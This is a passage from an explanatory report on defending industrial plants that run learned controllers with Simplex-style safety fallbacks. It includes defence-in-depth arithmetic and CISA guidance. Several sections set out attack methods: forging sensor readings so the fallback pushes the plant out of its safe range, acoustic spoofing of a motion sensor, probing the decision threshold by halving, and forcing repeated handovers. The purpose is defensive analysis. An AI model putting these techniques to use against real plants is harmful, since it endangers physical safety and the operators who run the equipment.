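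Bansal and colleagues argue that the safety layer may use a learned output that is independent of the function the layer backs up. They say lane detection qualifies because finding lanes and finding obstacles are separate tasks, and the car needs correct lanes to drive safely anyway. They prohibit the layer from using information that the obstacle detector depends on, because one error could mislead both the detector and its backup.

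They also calculate what happens if the lane and obstacle detectors both fail. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error causes unsafe driving directly, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer. The chance of unsafe driving is then:

- with no safety layer, f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
- with the earlier safety layer, f₁
- with the new one, f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

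With invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 91%, 10% and about 51%. The new design loses much of the protection against a double failure but causes fewer needless stops.

That trade-off may be worthwhile if double failures are rare accidents, but an attacker can try to cause one on purpose. The network in the simulation estimates lanes and obstacles from the same camera and laser data, so one misleading input might corrupt both estimates. An attacker who moves the apparent lane boundary could make the system release the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. Bansal and colleagues assume working sensors, correct lane detection and stationary obstacles, so their results provide little evidence about security. A plant that may face attackers should probably use learned information in its safety layer only if that information comes from different sensors.

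### Forged readings

All these safety proofs assume accurate readings, so a covert attack can hide the plant's true state from the decision module. Because this plant is unstable, adding only 0.1 to each command would take the state from 0 past 5 in 14 steps.

Forged readings can also make the fallback itself push the plant out of the recoverable set. Suppose x is actually 0 but the attacker reports 4. The module hands over to the fallback, which gives the command −1 to lower x. If the false readings continue, x goes to −1, −2.2, −3.64 and −5.37. The fourth value is outside the recoverable set, even though the fallback has followed its verified rule correctly.

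Bulusu notes that Simplex does not deal with false sensor signals, and secure hardware alone cannot fix the problem. For example, an attacker can make some drones unstable by playing a tone at a motion sensor's resonant frequency, which causes the sensor to send false readings even over a secure wire.

The defender can allow for small errors. If no false reading can differ from the truth by more than e, the module should act at 3.33 − e. With e = 1 it acts at 2.33, and the learned controller loses 30% of its range. A detector that exposes larger errors could in principle supply the value of e, and secret changes to the plant could contribute directly to the safety proof in this way.

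Most of the detectors described earlier catch an attack only with some probability or after some delay, but a proof needs a firm limit. Secret changes can make the fallback more likely to work in practice, but they rarely justify a smaller e in the proof. A separate sensor that is wired straight to the decision module and uses a different physical principle, such as a float switch near the top of a tank, is usually better evidence.

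### Probing the threshold and forcing handovers

An attacker who can disturb the plant slightly may be able to find the decision module's threshold, because the pattern of commands changes when the fallback takes over. By halving the possible range with each attempt, he could locate a threshold between 0 and 5 to within 0.01 in nine attempts. None of the tests above included such an attacker. Knowing the threshold would not invalidate the proof, which allows for the worst command at the threshold, but a threshold that keeps the plant safe only while it stays secret is the wrong one to use.

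The defender can still vary the threshold at random, provided every value is safe. In the one-state plant, the threshold could move between 2.5 and 3.33. This would make it harder for an attacker to keep the plant just below the limit, but the learned controller would lose some of its range. The plant stays safe even if the seed for these changes leaks.

Knowing the threshold is more useful to an attacker who wants to force needless handovers. He can push the state just past it, send one false reading, or slow the software in a design like S3A. The plant stays safe if the readings are true, but a factory that keeps falling back to minimum output may lose a lot of money. An attacker might need only to park something beside the lane to trigger the earlier safety layer in the driving tests.

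The defender should limit how often the fallback returns control to the decision module. After several handovers in an hour, for example, the fallback could keep control until a person has checked the plant. Limiting the number of handovers to the fallback would be dangerous, because an attacker could use up the quota and then attack when the fallback could no longer take over. Operators also need a fallback that they can tolerate for several hours, or they may be tempted to switch the decision module off.

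### How much do the layers add?

Defence in depth works best when the layers fail for different reasons. The following probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that an attacker who is already in the network learns the plant despite concealment with probability 0.5. He then evades a moving-target detector with probability 0.2, and the fallback fails to keep the plant safe with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent and harm requires all three, the chance of harm is

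0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Now suppose that one device at the plant holds the encryption key and the seed, and also relays the sensor readings. An attacker who takes over this device defeats all three layers at once. If he manages this with probability 0.05, the chance of harm becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051

or about one in twenty. The shared device accounts for nearly all of the risk.

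| Change to the defence | Independent layers | With the shared device |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 5.1% |
| Remove concealment | 0.20% | 5.2% |
| Remove the moving target | 0.50% | 5.5% |
| Remove the fallback | 10% | 14.5% |
| Make the fallback ten times as reliable | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| Make the shared device five times as hard to take over | – | 1.1% |

With these numbers, an owner who already has all three layers should next spend money on reducing the layers' reliance on the shared device. The owner could keep the seed and the encryption key on separate hardware, and connect at least one sensor to the decision module by another route.

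Layers can also depend on each other without sharing a device. An attacker who has learned how the plant behaves is more likely to evade the detector, and false readings that fool the detector may also fool the decision module. The calculation should therefore use the chance that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If those chances were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the chance that all three layers fail would be 4%, or forty times the first estimate. Most owners will not know these figures accurately, but they can list what each layer needs to work and look for anything that more than one layer needs.

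### What the official guidance recommends

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other government agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It gives voluntary advice to owners of critical infrastructure who use AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It agrees with the Simplex approach on the need for a fallback, advising owners to make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so.

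It does not explain how to choose those thresholds. In one of its examples, the system reverts when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety limits, but in the one-state plant the decision to revert has to depend on the state. A learned controller may have performed perfectly for a year and still be one bad command away from an unrecoverable state. The Simplex calculation provides a way to choose the thresholds, at least for plants that engineers can model well enough.

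The guidance also advises owners to involve people in important decisions and to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. It acknowledges that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The one-state plant can go from 0 to past 5 in four steps, or 0.4 seconds at ten steps a second, which is too fast for an operator to make the handover. People can decide when to return control to the learned controller and whether to approve a proposed change of mode. If the plant is a large water tank, a person may have enough time to make the handover too.

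CISA's advice on sensors suits a decision module well. It suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or what they can see and hear. Even if an attacker falsifies every signal on the network, someone standing next to an overflowing tank may still notice it. Staff should also keep the skills to run the plant manually.

Under the guidance, owners should protect network diagrams, logic diagrams and other engineering records, which it says have lasting value to attackers. But they should also log the AI's inputs, outputs and decisions, so they need the controlled access for auditors described earlier. The guidance also warns that false alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime. An attacker who forces handovers has the same effect.

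Finally, the guidance tells owners to update their safety procedures and incident plans to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass it. A plant with a moving-target defence should also plan for failures such as a stolen seed, a valve stuck between two modes, and a control room whose copy of the sequence no longer matches the plant's. Staff should rehearse their response to each of these with the learned controller switched off.
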